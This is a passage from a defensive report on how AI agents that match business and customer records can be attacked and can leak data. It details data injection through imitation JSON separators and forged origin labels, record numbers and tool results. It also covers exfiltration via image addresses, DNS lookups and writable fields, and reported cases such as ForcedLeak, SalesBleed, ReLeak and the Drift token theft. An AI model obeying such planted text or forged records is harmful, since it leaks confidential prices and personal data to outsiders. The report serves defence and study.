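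Models also read descriptions that older matching software ignored, which gives outsiders more text to falsify. In *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), OpenSanctions, which maintains a database of sanctioned people and politicians, says it now has two models judge each doubtful pair of records. One decides whether the records match, the other looks for reasons to reject that decision, and a person settles any disagreement. In one case, two records of a Chinese politician agreed on name, birth month and ethnicity, but the second model found that they placed him in different provincial delegations.

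OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually plant a sentence in an official biography saying that a minister has never been involved in money laundering, and it calls this a prompt injection. But under the clerk test it is a false value, because a human reader would also take the sentence as a claim about the minister. Using two models wouldn't necessarily help, since both would read the same biography.

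### How imitation separators work

The thief at Tarnbeck has a reason to forge data only if data from purchasing outranks data from the portal. The thief would then have to make the account ending in 9026 look as if it came from purchasing.

In the notation that Choi and colleagues use for planted commands (instructions I, trusted data T, untrusted data U and attacker's text A), data injection succeeds if

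LLM(I, (T, U ∥ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ∥ A, U))

The attacker's text is in the delivery remarks on the left and among the trusted data, such as the origin labels, on the right. The model still compares two suppliers as instructed, but it uses data the attacker provided.

Software usually passes records to a model in a structured format such as JSON, which puts quotation marks around names and values and braces around each record. This punctuation also separates trusted from untrusted text. For example, an e-mail program fills in the sender's address itself but copies the body from the message, and only the punctuation shows where one ends and the other begins. If the body contains a quotation mark, the software puts a backslash before it so that a parser, a program that splits up data by exact rules, treats the mark as an ordinary character.

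A language model does not apply those rules. The backslash and the quotation mark are tokens in its input like any others, so text that looks roughly like the end of one record and the start of another can have the same effect as a real boundary. Choi and colleagues found that, unlike in SQL injection, approximate punctuation was enough. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 41.8% of the time with backslashed quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones, and 38.8% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks.

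The attack also worked in real products. The researchers posted a comment on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and included in its text a forged second comment that appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers. They then asked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to apply the maintainer's fix. All three treated the forged comment as real and ran the attacker's command once the user had approved it.

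On a shopping site, the researchers wrote a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same reference number as the real "Buy Now" button. Browser agents that were supposed to summarise the reviews tried to open the rest of the text and clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attack worked on three browser agents, including Claude in Chrome. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the problems the researchers reported.

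### How often models accepted forged data

To measure the weakness in the models themselves, Choi and colleagues prepared 157 test cases. Of these, 112 used JSON data (calendar events, stored files, e-mails, GitHub issues and comments, and reviews of academic papers) and 45 used web pages. In each category, the attacker could write in one field, such as the text of a comment, and wanted to corrupt another, such as its author. The models had to answer simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

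| Model | Successful attacks, JSON data | Successful attacks, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The JSON figures are for forgeries that imitated a complete record. When the attacker's text contained only loose fields that did not form a valid record, 11.8% to 20.0% of attacks succeeded. Against some models, forgery was easier in web pages, probably because the software that prepares the pages does not alter separators in an outsider's text, so the attacker can use real ones.

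With so few cases, the differences of a few percentage points between models on JSON may be due to chance. The models also answered only 81% to 85% of the JSON questions correctly when there was no attack. Even so, every model accepted forged data in almost a third or more of the JSON attacks.

An agent that resists planted commands can still be misled by forged data. The GPT-5.2 agent that followed 0.2% of planted commands was misled by 49.1% of 108 data injections in the same simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. It had been trained to treat instructions in data as suspicious, but a forged author's name isn't an instruction. Choi and colleagues found that most defences designed to stop commands also did little against forged data.

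All six models now have successors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The successors may well handle false or forged data better, but their scores against planted commands are weak evidence of that, because GPT-5.2 did very well against planted commands and still did badly on false or forged data.

### Forging parts of the Tarnbeck records

None of these tests used supplier records or a master data system, so applying their results to Tarnbeck is an inference based on the similarity between the study's data and the data in a matching prompt. Both contain trust anchors, which are pieces of data that a model relies on to determine what to treat as true or which item to act on. The table lists the likely anchors in the Tarnbeck prompt with the closest equivalents that Choi and colleagues attacked.

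| Trust anchor | Closest equivalent in the study | What a forgery might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary between records | Second e-mail inside an e-mail's body | The remarks look like another supplier record |
| Record number | File number; number of a web button | The proposal names the wrong supplier |
| Origin label | E-mail sender; comment author | A portal value gains purchasing's authority |
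| Date of last change | Start time of a calendar event | An old value looks like the newest |
| Approval status | Status of a reviewed paper | An unchecked account looks approved |
| Result of an earlier tool call | Contents of a code change under review | A check that nobody made appears to have passed |

The most direct way to get around the rule that purchasing outranks the portal would be to forge an origin label. After "Use gate 3, ring ahead" in the remarks, the thief would add text imitating the end of the portal record and the start of a new record from purchasing, with the account ending in 9026. A model that accepted the forgery would see two purchasing records with different accounts, one of which matched the portal record. It might then reasonably propose 9026.

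The forgery can affect the choice of account only if the model itself applies the ranking, as an agent that selects the attributes of the golden record might. If ordinary software reads the origin labels from the database and applies the ranking, the forgery has no effect on that choice. It could still affect the match if the model decides whether the two records belong together.

Forging a record number takes more care, because the software will reject the merge if the number isn't in the database. The attacker has to use a real number, just as the false "Read More" button used the number of the "Buy Now" button. Suppose the manufacturer numbers its suppliers in sequence, and number 2210 is a paint company. An imitation record in the remarks could combine Tarnbeck's name and tax number with supplier number 2210. The model would mistake this for a perfect duplicate and propose merging Tarnbeck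 with 2210, and the software would merge Tarnbeck with the paint company. If the merged record kept the account ending in 9026, the thief would receive the paint company's payments too.

A forged tool result could make an agent skip a check. In one demonstration, Choi and colleagues asked coding agents to examine a change to a program and accept it if it looked good. In the change's description, the attacker had imitated the agent's own request for the code and a harmless reply. The agents accepted the change without fetching the real code, which was malicious. An agent that must confirm who owns a bank account before merging two supplier records might be vulnerable in the same way if the remarks contained what looked like a completed confirmation.

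The attacker needs to know roughly how the prompt is laid out, and may be able to learn this from a product's documentation or from open-source code. Smith and colleagues, for example, published their entire matching prompt, in which simple text headings separate the two records and each record lists the datasets it came from. If a company reused this layout, attackers could copy it. Because inexact separators often work, a supplier who has seen only a similar system might also succeed.

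Field length also limits forgery, because a complete imitation record takes up more room than a short command. A small field may fit only an incomplete forgery, which is less successful. But Choi and colleagues' attacks used fields such as file names and the titles of calendar events and papers, so a supplier's name field might hold enough text to mislead a model.

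## How an attacker gets data out through the model

A salesperson at Tarnbeck who knew the manufacturer's internal contract price of €41.20 could ask for €41.19 at the next renewal and probably get it. The portal hides the price, but the model that compares the two Tarnbeck records can read it. The salesperson could therefore write a command in the delivery remarks telling the model to reveal it. Moving confidential data to a place an attacker can read is called exfiltration. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password here, because the supplier can use its own portal account.

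### Three conditions

An attacker can get data out through a model only if the model reads untrusted text, can reach confidential data, and can send information somewhere the attacker can read it. The programmer and blogger Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The Tarnbeck comparison meets all three conditions if the model reads the remarks, reads the price, and can write to a field that appears in the portal.

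Removing any one of them stops the attack. The software could leave the delivery remarks out of the prompt, since they don't help determine whether two records describe the same firm. The salesperson would then have to fit a command into a shorter field, such as the company name. If the software withheld every field the supplier can write, no command would reach the model. The software could also leave out the price, which doesn't help with matching either, so a model that obeyed the command would have no price to reveal. But an agent with a tool for fetching records could look up the price, so its tools must not have access to the price either.

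The manufacturer could prevent this leak by limiting the model's answers to "match", "no match" and "unsure", and showing them only to a steward. The command could still affect the model, but the model's answer could not include the number.

Limiting a model's answers reduces what can leak but does not always prevent leaks. The supplier can still learn a little if it can find out which answer the model gave, for example because the portal shows two records before a merge and one after it. The planted command could then ask for a merge only if the price is above €40. Each answer halves the range of possible prices. If the salesperson already knows that the price is between €35 and €45, there are about 1,000 possible values to the nearest cent, and ten answers are enough to find the price, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This would be slow and much harder than reading the price in a text field, and the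 model would have to obey every time.

Several models can also meet the three conditions between them. The matching model might have no access to prices but copy Tarnbeck's remarks into the golden record during a correct merge. A month later, a purchasing assistant that can see prices might read those remarks and write its answer to a field that the portal displays. A company that checked each model separately could conclude that both were safe.

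### How an image address carries data

The best-documented way to get data out is through an image. Many chat programs let a model include a picture in its answer by giving the picture's web address, which the user's browser then requests. The address can contain extra text after the site's name, and the server can log the full address. If a model puts the price "4120" at the end of an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read it in the log. The user may see only a small or broken picture.

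Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on a Bing agent on June 18, 2023, according to a history of the technique by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Two years later, Aim Labs used an e-mail to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attack, EchoLeak, was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the standard scale and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

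Software makers responded with lists of permitted addresses. A browser can enforce such a list through a content security policy, which specifies the sites a page may load images from. The browser should then block image requests to the attacker's server.

### ForcedLeak: an expired domain on the trusted list

Two attacks on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, are the closest published parallels to the Tarnbeck case because in both the attacker wrote into a business record. Both attacks started with Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a contact form on a company's public website and saves each entry in its customer database as a lead, a record of a possible customer. Anyone can fill in the form, whereas a supplier has to log in to Tarnbeck's portal.

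The security company Noma found the first attack, ForcedLeak, and reported it to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gave its severity as 9.4 and wrote that it affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a repost of the report Noma published on September 25.

The attacker put the planted text in the form's description field, which is long enough for several instructions. Nothing happened until an employee asked the agent about that lead. According to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, the text was a numbered list that began with harmless questions, including one about mixing colours. These were followed by instructions to get the e-mail addresses of the company's leads and to end the answer with a picture whose web address contained them. When the employee's browser loaded the picture, it sent the e-mail addresses to the attacker.

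Salesforce had a content security policy that should have blocked the request, but a domain on its list of trusted domains had expired. The researchers bought it for five dollars (updategamers, 2025). Nobody had checked who owned the listed domains, so the policy still allowed the browser to send the data there.

Salesforce regained control of the domain and began to enforce its Trusted URLs list on agent output, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The two measures blocked the route used to send data out, but did not stop a visitor from writing instructions in the form or an agent from reading them.

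### SalesBleed: domain lookups

A year later, researchers at Zenity attacked Agentforce through the same form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attack, SalesBleed, which Zenity published on September 24, 2026. The planted text again sat in a lead until an employee asked the agent to process the record (Antipov, 2026, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*). The text contained instructions for the agent to look up other companies' names and deal sizes.

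Those deal sizes are about as sensitive as Tarnbeck's contract price, and they were in records other than the lead that contained the command. The agent could read them because it had a tool for querying records. Zenity noted that the attacker could have requested anything that tool could access, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

This time the Trusted URLs control was in force, and the attack got round it using the domain name system, or DNS. Before a computer can contact a website, it has to find the numerical address for the site's name. It sends the name to a DNS server, which passes the request along until it reaches a server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that last server and record every request it receives. The attacker can invent any number of names within the domain, so a lookup of a name beginning with "4120" delivers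 Tarnbeck's price even if the computer never opens a page or loads an image.

A domain name can hold only about 250 characters, with at most 63 in each part between dots. An attacker would need many lookups to steal a whole customer database this way, but only one to steal a contract price.

Zenity told Salesforce about the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the flaw that had let data past the Trusted URLs control on August 18, at least seven weeks later. According to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), the attack could also make the agent post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, where employees might trust a message from their own company's agent.

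ForcedLeak and SalesBleed were both demonstrations by researchers, and the published accounts mention no thefts by criminals. In the time between them, Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to take data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that attackers exploited these flaws in practice. However, the entry is AI-generated and describes flaws that a security company discovered and both vendors then patched, so its claim of real attacks is probably a misreading of a successful demonstration.

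The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. An image request or a domain lookup looks like ordinary traffic, and most companies would have no reason to link it to a sentence in a web form. But criminals who sell or publish stolen data usually make themselves known, so large thefts of this kind would probably have been discovered.

### Writing the data where an outsider can read it

An agent that maintains master data can leak data without an image, link or domain lookup, because its job is to write to records, some of which outsiders can read. If the model copies the contract price into any field that the portal displays, such as the delivery remarks, Tarnbeck can read it. Carriers can read the remarks too, and if the manufacturer synchronises supplier records with a partner, the price will also go to the partner's database.

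The planted command could ask the model to tidy up the remarks and add a reference number. The proposal would then change "Use gate 3, ring ahead" to "Use gate 3, ring ahead, ref. 4120", where 4120 stands for a price of €41.20. A steward who looked at the proposal would see a minor correction to a harmless field, and a filter that searched for "41.20" or a euro sign would not find the price. A price written this way would also fit in a field that accepts only digits.

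Ataccama's agents could not change the remarks this way because they cannot draft edits to single fields. CluedIn's enrichment feature could, if the model had access to the price and an administrator had chosen a field that the supplier can read.

A merge can disclose data even if the model never copies any. If a planted command or an imitation record led the agent to merge Tarnbeck with the paint company, the two firms would share a golden record. The portal might then show Tarnbeck the paint company's bank account and tax number, because it would treat them as Tarnbeck's own. Even an agent that can draft only merges can therefore cause this kind of disclosure. The merge would not reveal the internal contract price, which the portal hides from every supplier.

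The security company General Analysis demonstrated the write path in 2025 with Supabase, a cloud database service. Its researchers set up a fictional company whose customers could open support tickets and put instructions for an AI assistant in one of the tickets. When a developer asked a coding assistant to show the latest tickets, the assistant read the instructions. The assistant's database account was exempt from the rules that limit which rows a user can see, so it could open a table of secret access tokens unrelated to support. It copied the tokens into a new message in the same ticket, where the attacker could see them by reloading the page.

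In that demonstration, the assistant wrote the data to the company's own database, and the company's own website showed it to the person who had opened the ticket, so the data never went to an unknown server. Tarnbeck's remarks could serve as the ticket, the contract price as the token, and the portal as the page that the attacker reloads. However, the two cases are similar only in design, and the demonstration gives no success rate.

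*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents During Task Execution* (Alizadeh et al., 2025) measured how often agents leaked personal data they had seen while doing a task. The study extended the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces, with attacks that asked the agent to pass on such data. On average, about 20% of attacks succeeded across 16 tasks, and about 15% across a larger set of 48. Leaks were most common when the legitimate task itself involved extracting data or authorising something, which made the attacker's request look like part of the task.

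Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, so its rates are now mainly of historical interest, but one finding may still apply. Most of the models withheld passwords even when they followed the rest of the planted command, but they gave away other personal data, and they gave away passwords more often when the attacker also asked for one or two other details. A model can learn from its training that passwords are secret. Training gives it much less basis for treating a price such as €41.20 as secret, because most prices are public and each company has its own rules about which are confidential. A company therefore should not expect a model to protect its contract prices as well as it protects its passwords.

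An attacker can sometimes get data out through a field or message that they cannot read themselves. Willison (2026) described a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft product whose agents could send e-mails to the user's own inbox without approval. The e-mails could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to the attacker. The agent could also leak download links from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, that worked without a login and let the attacker download whole files. A steward's review task could have the same weakness if the software displays images in an agent's comments, because the steward would trigger the leak by opening the task.

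### ReLeak: three exits from Microsoft 365 Copilot

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. These are the most recent findings, and they show that data can leave a general-purpose assistant in many ways. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, which had bought the company that discovered EchoLeak, and the same team did the research for both.

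All three attacks started with an e-mail that contained planted instructions. The victim did not have to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieved the e-mail as possibly relevant and followed its instructions, using the victim's own access rights to find confidential data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of the attacks. The attacks differed in how they got the data out.

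| What Copilot produced | How the data left | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| An image in its answer | The browser asked Microsoft's Bing service for the image, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server | November 15, 2026 |
| A saved Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file | Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background and sent out the data in a link it contained | November 11, 2026 |
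| A program, run in a sandbox | The program sent the data straight to an outside server | September 17, 2026 |

The saved files are the closest parallel to master data, because Copilot only had to write to the company's own storage. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that, in tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, without anyone having to open the file. An employee watching the chat window would not have seen it leave. Master data systems also have software that processes new values in the background, for example to check a supplier's website or create a preview of a document. If any of this software opens links, a model can send data out through a link in a record.

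Copilot runs the programs it writes in an isolated sandbox. Microsoft stated in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave this sandbox, but researchers found a way around the restriction. Microsoft initially rated the flaw 7.4 for severity and later raised the rating to 8.6.

Cato reported the three problems between July 29 and August 20, so the image exit stayed open for about three months after Microsoft could have learned of it. Microsoft applied the fixes on its own servers, so customers did not have to install them but also could not have applied them earlier. Cato knew of no victims when it published. It had found the flaws using AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can automate the search in the same way, so looking for an exit that the vendor has missed takes less work.

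### Controls on outgoing channels

A company can try to restrict where data may go instead of making the model resist planted text. The advantage is that ordinary software can enforce these restrictions even when the model has been deceived. The published attacks show where such restrictions have failed.

Removing links and images from a model's answers stops the browser from requesting them. But a filter that does this has to cover every place where software will later process the output. Copilot Cowork's e-mails carried data out through an inbox, and the files in ReLeak carried it out through a storage service. A filter on the chat window alone would not have stopped either. SalesBleed got data past a filter that was meant to remove untrusted addresses. Users who need links for their work may also ask for exceptions, and an attacker could use any of these to get data out.

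Lists of permitted addresses are less disruptive, because trusted images and links still work. The ForcedLeak attack got around such a list because a domain still on it was available to buy. A company can prevent this by removing domains it no longer needs and checking that the others have not expired or changed owners.

A harder problem is a trusted site that forwards requests to other sites. In June 2026, the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, an attack that could steal e-mails, meeting details and one-time login codes if the victim clicked a link (Taler, 2026). According to The Next Web, Copilot's answer contained an image address on Bing, which the browser was allowed to contact. Bing then fetched the image from the attacker's server. The browser's policy did not apply to that second request because Bing's computers made it. Weeks after Varonis published its findings, ReLeak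 used a similar route without needing a click. A list of permitted addresses controls only the first recipient, so it should not include any service that will fetch an address chosen by someone else.

Network limits apply to programs as well as browsers. A company can run an agent on a machine that can contact only the master data system and the model provider. ReLeak's third attack shows that this isolation may be weaker than the vendor promises, so a company should test it. The limits should also cover domain lookups, because a firewall that blocks web traffic may still allow lookups of any domain name. A stricter set-up allows lookups only for names on a list. These limits still don't cover other machines that process the agent's output, such as the servers that opened the links in Copilot's files.

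None of these controls blocks the write path. When Tarnbeck's salesperson reads "ref. 4120" in the portal, the data has moved only from the manufacturer's database to its own website, which any list of permitted addresses must include. Blocking this path requires controlling which values a model may write to fields that outsiders can read.

Faisal concludes pessimistically from ReLeak that every new capability of an assistant gives data another way out. That fairly describes Copilot, which has to search e-mail, display images, save files and run programs. An agent that matches supplier records can work without images, code or general internet access, so a company can turn those off and lose little. The main exception is web search, which Reltio's agent can use. If an agent with web search also sees confidential prices, it could leak a price in a search query or in the address of a page it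 opens. The manufacturer could give the search to a separate agent that never sees the internal contract price. Tarnbeck's website could still mislead that agent about the company's address, but it could not get the €41.20 price from it.

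## How data leaks without any injection

Confidential data can leak from a matching pipeline even if nobody tries to manipulate the model. Every comparison leaves copies of the records behind, and the software that makes the comparison stores credentials for the customer database that an attacker can steal.

Data protection law covers people rather than companies, so Tarnbeck is a poor example of some of these leaks. Ines Keller, an invented private customer, buys spare parts in the manufacturer's web shop. Her shop record contains her name, date of birth, postal address and e-mail address. The service desk's record for an Ines Kellner in the same apartment building contains a telephone number and a free-text note about a disputed refund. An agent has to decide whether the two records describe the same person.

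### The copies that one comparison leaves

The software sends both records to a model provider in a prompt. The manufacturer usually keeps the prompt in its own logs too, along with a trace of each step the agent took. If a steward overrules the agent, a developer may save the two records in a test set for the next version of the prompt.

Keller's record may also be in the index that the software searches for candidate matches. Some indexes store an embedding of each record, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. Finally, the manufacturer may fine-tune a model by training it further on the stewards' past decisions.

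The periods in the table for copies at a provider come from OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt at the provider | Automated safety checks; sometimes approved reviewers | Up to 30 days by default |
| The company's logs and traces | Developers, operations staff and any outside logging service | As long as the company chooses |
| Test set | Developers and testers; the provider, if it hosts the set | Until someone deletes it |
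| Search index | Anyone who can reach its storage | Until someone deletes it, and sometimes longer |
| Fine-tuned model | Anyone who can query it; developers can also read the training file | Until someone deletes the model and the file |

A stored prompt is plain text, so anyone who gains access to it can read Keller's date of birth. OpenAI does not train its models on data from its developer services unless the customer agrees. But if the manufacturer submits a backlog of customer pairs through OpenAI's batch service, the data stay there until someone deletes them. Anthropic deletes prompts from its developer service within 30 days but can keep them for up to two years if its automated checks flag a violation of its rules, according to its article *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

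A court can also override a deletion schedule. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes an order in the newspaper's lawsuit to keep content that the company would normally have deleted within 30 days. The order covered most API customers, but not those with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had stored none of their data. The obligation ended on September 26, 2025, but in October OpenAI was still holding some data from April to September.

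The company's own working copies may be easier to reach than the provider's, since more people and programs handle them. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that AI agents put more than 13,000 images into public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. An agent that tests a matching screen on real customers could leak Keller's record in the same way. Testing with invented customers would avoid this, but developers want real pairs in their test sets because those contain the mistakes people actually make.

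### Recovering text from an index

Companies sometimes store embeddings instead of text because they believe this protects privacy, since an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested how much of the text an attacker could rebuild. In the attack, one model guesses the text from its embedding. A second model then corrects the guess up to five times, each time using the difference between the guess's embedding and the original embedding.

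The researchers tested the attack on 800 texts in each category, each 60 to 80 characters long. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. For GTR-base, an older open model, it recovered 14.8% and 11.1%, respectively. Many of the health prompts may have been easy to guess because they began with the same stock phrases.

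Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which make up most of a customer record. The attack did worst on short pieces of code, so text that doesn't read like a sentence may be harder to rebuild. But an attacker who already knows most of a record can test guesses for the missing part instead of rebuilding the whole record. Suppose a thief has the index and knows Keller's name, address and e-mail address, as well as how the software arranges the fields. The thief can compute an embedding for each possible date of birth, about 36,500 over a hundred years, and see which one matches the stored embedding.

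Deleting Keller's entry may not remove it either. Some indexes only mark an entry as deleted and leave its embedding in storage. *Ghost Vectors*, a June 2026 paper, applied the same kind of attack to 500 such embeddings. The rebuilt texts matched the originals only in part, scoring 0.207 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

*Ghost Vectors* (2026) also tested a defence that multiplies every embedding by a secret orthogonal matrix T, which reduced the score to 0.073. But the server has to keep T in its settings, and anyone who obtains it can undo the multiplication with the transpose T⊤. Doing this brought the score back up to 0.215. The paper instead proposes encrypting the embeddings and regularly destroying the old key, after which nobody can read what the index left behind.

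Encryption hides an index's contents but not necessarily how it is used. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) shows that someone who observes searches of an encrypted index can group related records by noting which ones are returned together. In a customer index, those groups might reveal that two records are probably duplicates or otherwise similar, but they would not reveal Keller's address.

### Recovering text from a fine-tuned model

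A matching model learns from pairs of records and the steward's decision on each. It may memorize personal data in those records even though it is trained to answer only "match" or "no match". *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined personal data that appeared only in the input and found that models became more confident in predicting them after fine-tuning. One way to extract such data is to give the model the exact text that came before a name or number in training and let it continue.

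How often an item appeared in the training data poorly predicted whether it leaked, so a customer with one record is not necessarily safer than one with fifty. The effect of fine-tuning depended on the model's size. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) revealed more personal data than smaller models even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the amount they revealed.

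These models are small by current standards, but a company that trains its own matching model might well choose one of this size. If Keller then asked the company to erase her data, as is her right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, it would have trouble complying, because it cannot find and delete one customer in a model's parameters the way it can delete a row from a test set. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without her record.

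### Answers based on someone else's access rights

A warehouse clerk at the manufacturer is allowed to see customers' delivery addresses but not the service desk's notes. The clerk asks the agent whether Keller has a duplicate record. The agent runs under one account that can read everything, and it answers that Kellner is probably the same person because the note about the disputed refund mentions one of Keller's orders. The clerk has now learned about the refund without doing anything wrong. This happened because the database checked only the agent's access rights, not the clerk's.

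The agent's written explanations can expose the same information to more people. If its comment on a merge quotes the refund note, everyone who can open the steward's task can read the quotation, whether or not they have access to the original field.

Customer portals without any AI have the same weakness. The Hacker News' *One Attacker Has Scraped Both Salesforce and ServiceNow Portals Since 2025* (2026) reports on research by the security company Reco. On both platforms, people who visit a portal without logging in use a shared guest account, which the portal's owner can restrict but not delete. One server had been collecting records for more than a year from portals whose guest accounts could read too much. One target logged over 560,000 events from that server. The portals gave out only what the guest account had permission to read, so the attacker exploited no software flaw.

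The usual remedy is to make the agent query the database with the rights of the person asking. The clerk's agent would then never retrieve the refund note. This works for questions but not for matching, because an agent limited to delivery addresses often couldn't tell whether Keller and Kellner are the same person. The manufacturer could run the matching in the background under a broader account, store only the decision, and show the reasons to stewards who are allowed to read both records. Even the decision can reveal sensitive information if one source is, for example, a list of customers in debt.

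### A wrong merge as a data breach

If the agent merges the records of two neighbours, Keller and Kellner, Keller sees Kellner's telephone number and orders when she next logs in to the web shop. Kellner's next invoice may also go to Keller's e-mail address.

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach can be accidental, and regulators count a letter sent to the wrong person as one. If Keller's and Kellner's records are wrongly merged but only stewards with access to both see the result, the main problem is accuracy, which is a separate duty under the GDPR. Once Keller can see Kellner's details, the merge has probably become an unauthorised disclosure.

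Under the law as it took effect in 2018, a company must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European Commission has since proposed easing this rule. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the person affected. A neighbour who sees an order for a spare part may cause no harm, but the risk would be high if the merge gave Kellner's telephone number to a violent former partner. The company must document all breaches, including those it doesn't report.

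Such merges may be common. At the 0.9% rate that Smith and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, an agent checking 10,000 pairs of customers would merge about 90 pairs of different people. A newer model or an easier set of pairs would produce fewer. Merging Tarnbeck with the paint company would usually fall outside the GDPR, because a company's bank account isn't personal data, but it could still breach a confidentiality agreement.

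### Stolen connections

When a company connects an outside tool to its customer database, the database gives the tool an OAuth token, a key that allows one program to use another without a password. The tool keeps the token so it can fetch data whenever it needs to. A thief who copies the token can usually do the same, and the requests look as if they come from the tool.

Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft, held many access tokens for Salesforce because companies that used it on their websites had connected it to their Salesforce databases. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, thieves had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. From August 8 to August 18, the thieves used the tokens to export data from those databases. Google told The Hacker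 News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google investigators, describes how the thieves searched the exported data for passwords and access keys to cloud services. The investigators concluded that the campaign's main purpose was to find such credentials.

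One victim, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the theft. The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce database on August 12 and spent several days counting records and learning how the support system worked. On August 17, they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious activity involving them.

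Cloudflare's support cases had free-text fields, and customers who needed help pasted in whatever seemed useful, including tokens Cloudflare had never asked for. The delivery remarks in Tarnbeck's record are the same kind of field, and a driver's gate code or a portal password could easily end up there. A thief could find it in seconds by searching thousands of remarks that an employee would have to read.

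In June 2026, attackers used the same method against customers of Klue, a market intelligence platform that companies connect to their sales databases. Huntress (2026), a security company whose data they stole, traces the break-in to a credential that Klue had created to try out an integration. Klue had abandoned the integration but left the credential active. On June 11, the attackers added code to Klue's systems to collect its customers' tokens, and they used the tokens to query the customers' databases directly.

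The thieves took price quotes, subscription prices, contact details and free-form notes by Huntress' sales staff on possible deals. They apparently exported everything the token could reach, because many of the stolen files contained nothing of value. A group called Icarus demanded that Huntress contact it within 48 hours and published the data on June 22. More than a dozen organisations have confirmed that the breach affected them, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

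Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports Klue's preliminary finding that the attacker had not touched content stored in Klue itself. A customer that had checked only how well Klue protected its own copies would have missed the danger. Millward also quotes the head of a firm that uses Huntress, who considered the stolen data relatively low level. That may be true of business telephone numbers, but Tarnbeck's salesperson would learn a great deal from a list of the manufacturer's prices.

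Neither theft was prompt injection, because the thieves did not plant any text for a model to read. Salesloft's customers could have lost the same data if Drift had been an ordinary contact form with the same token. The cases matter for AI tools because a matching agent needs a similar connection, often to several databases at once.

Cloudflare recommends giving each connected tool the least access it needs and accepting its requests only from known network addresses. An address limit should have blocked the thieves' rented servers in both cases. But the Klue attackers could also run commands on Klue's own servers, so they might have sent their queries from there. Narrower access would still have helped, since a thief with the matching agent's token cannot export notes that the agent isn't allowed to read. FINRA advises firms to look for large automated queries over short periods, but an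 alert would help little against a three-minute theft unless it stopped the export automatically.

### Sending fewer fields and keeping them for less time

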